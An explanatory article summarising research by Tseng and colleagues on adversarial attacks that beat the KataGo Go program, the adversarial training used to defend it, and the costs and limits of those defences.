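The defended networks are harder to beat, especially when they search. The undefended KataGo lost 72% of its games to the original adversary at 10 million visits per move. The May 2024 network lost 56% to the big adversary at 65,536 visits, and the ninth victim lost 42% to the ninth adversary at the same number of visits. Neither outside adversary won more than 5% of games against the ninth victim at 4,096 visits, and both had stopped improving in training.

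That does not prove the network is safe from outside attackers. Tseng and colleagues point out that the original adversary also made little progress for several hundred days of computation before it suddenly found an attack that worked against heavy search. The ninth adversary's success also shows that the network has exploitable weaknesses at high visits.

The researchers measured the defences against three standards. One is that a program should not make losing mistakes that an ordinary human player would avoid. All the defended networks fail it, because they lose rings that even an amateur could almost always save by capturing the group inside. Another is that training a successful adversary should take a lot of computation. Against every defended version of KataGo, it took a fraction of the victim's computation.

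The third standard is that a program should be able to correct its mistakes by searching longer. For comparison, the researchers had each network play against a copy of itself limited to 512 visits and measured how its win rate rose with more search. A defended network needs more visits to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat this copy, even though the copy is a far better Go player. The gift and atari adversaries are no harder to beat than the copy by this measure, and extra search counters them fairly well.

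Training against the attack made KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the ninth victim is rated 107 Elo below the network it started from and loses about two thirds of the games between them. It is still far stronger than any human, at roughly 5,000 Elo.

### The case for optimism

The most encouraging result is that defending against any particular attack took few resources. Training on two sets of new positions nearly eliminated the continuous and gift attacks within three months, and the nine victims needed days of computation while their opponents needed months or years. Tseng and colleagues conclude that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully secure.

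The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to find attacks. A defender who wants to stay ahead has to train the adversaries too, and this took 95% of the computation in the nine rounds. The researchers therefore suggest looking for faster ways to generate attacks. One candidate is latent adversarial training, which searches for harmful changes to a network's internal activations without having to find whole games that produce them. Another approach is to improve generalisation, so that fewer examples suffice.

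Other training methods might find the weakness without an adversary built for the purpose. A program could train against a varied population of opponents instead of only itself. DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego, uses a method that aims for a strategy no opponent can exploit. A program could also keep learning while under attack, instead of staying fixed as the victims did here. Tseng and colleagues did not test any of these ideas on Go.

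More of the same training may not be enough. KataGo had trained on rings for almost a year and a half by May 2024, and the big adversary still needed less than a year of computation on a single processor to beat it. But ring positions never made up more than a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's games, and the nine-round experiment ended when the researchers ran out of computation. Neither attempt tested the effect of training on a much larger and more varied collection of attacks.

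### KataGo's networks since May 2024

The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, but the newest KataGo network in it dates from May 2024. KataGo also began releasing stronger, larger networks that month, with 28 blocks and 512 channels. Tseng and colleagues did not attack these because they would first have had to merge a newer version of KataGo into their own modified copy, so their results do not show how well the larger networks evaluate rings.

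Greater playing strength alone is unlikely to have solved the problem. The researchers also tracked their vision transformer, and a small convolutional network trained for comparison, throughout self-play training. Both became vulnerable to the original adversary early on and lost to it more often as they grew stronger at ordinary Go. But unlike KataGo, neither trained on ring positions, so the comparison provides little evidence about what continued training on rings can achieve.

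A newer network would have to face an adversary trained to beat it before its resistance to older adversaries could count as evidence that it judges rings correctly. The original adversary won no games against the December 2023 network, and the continuous adversary won 3% against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits. But each network lost most of its games at 4,096 visits to an adversary trained to beat it.
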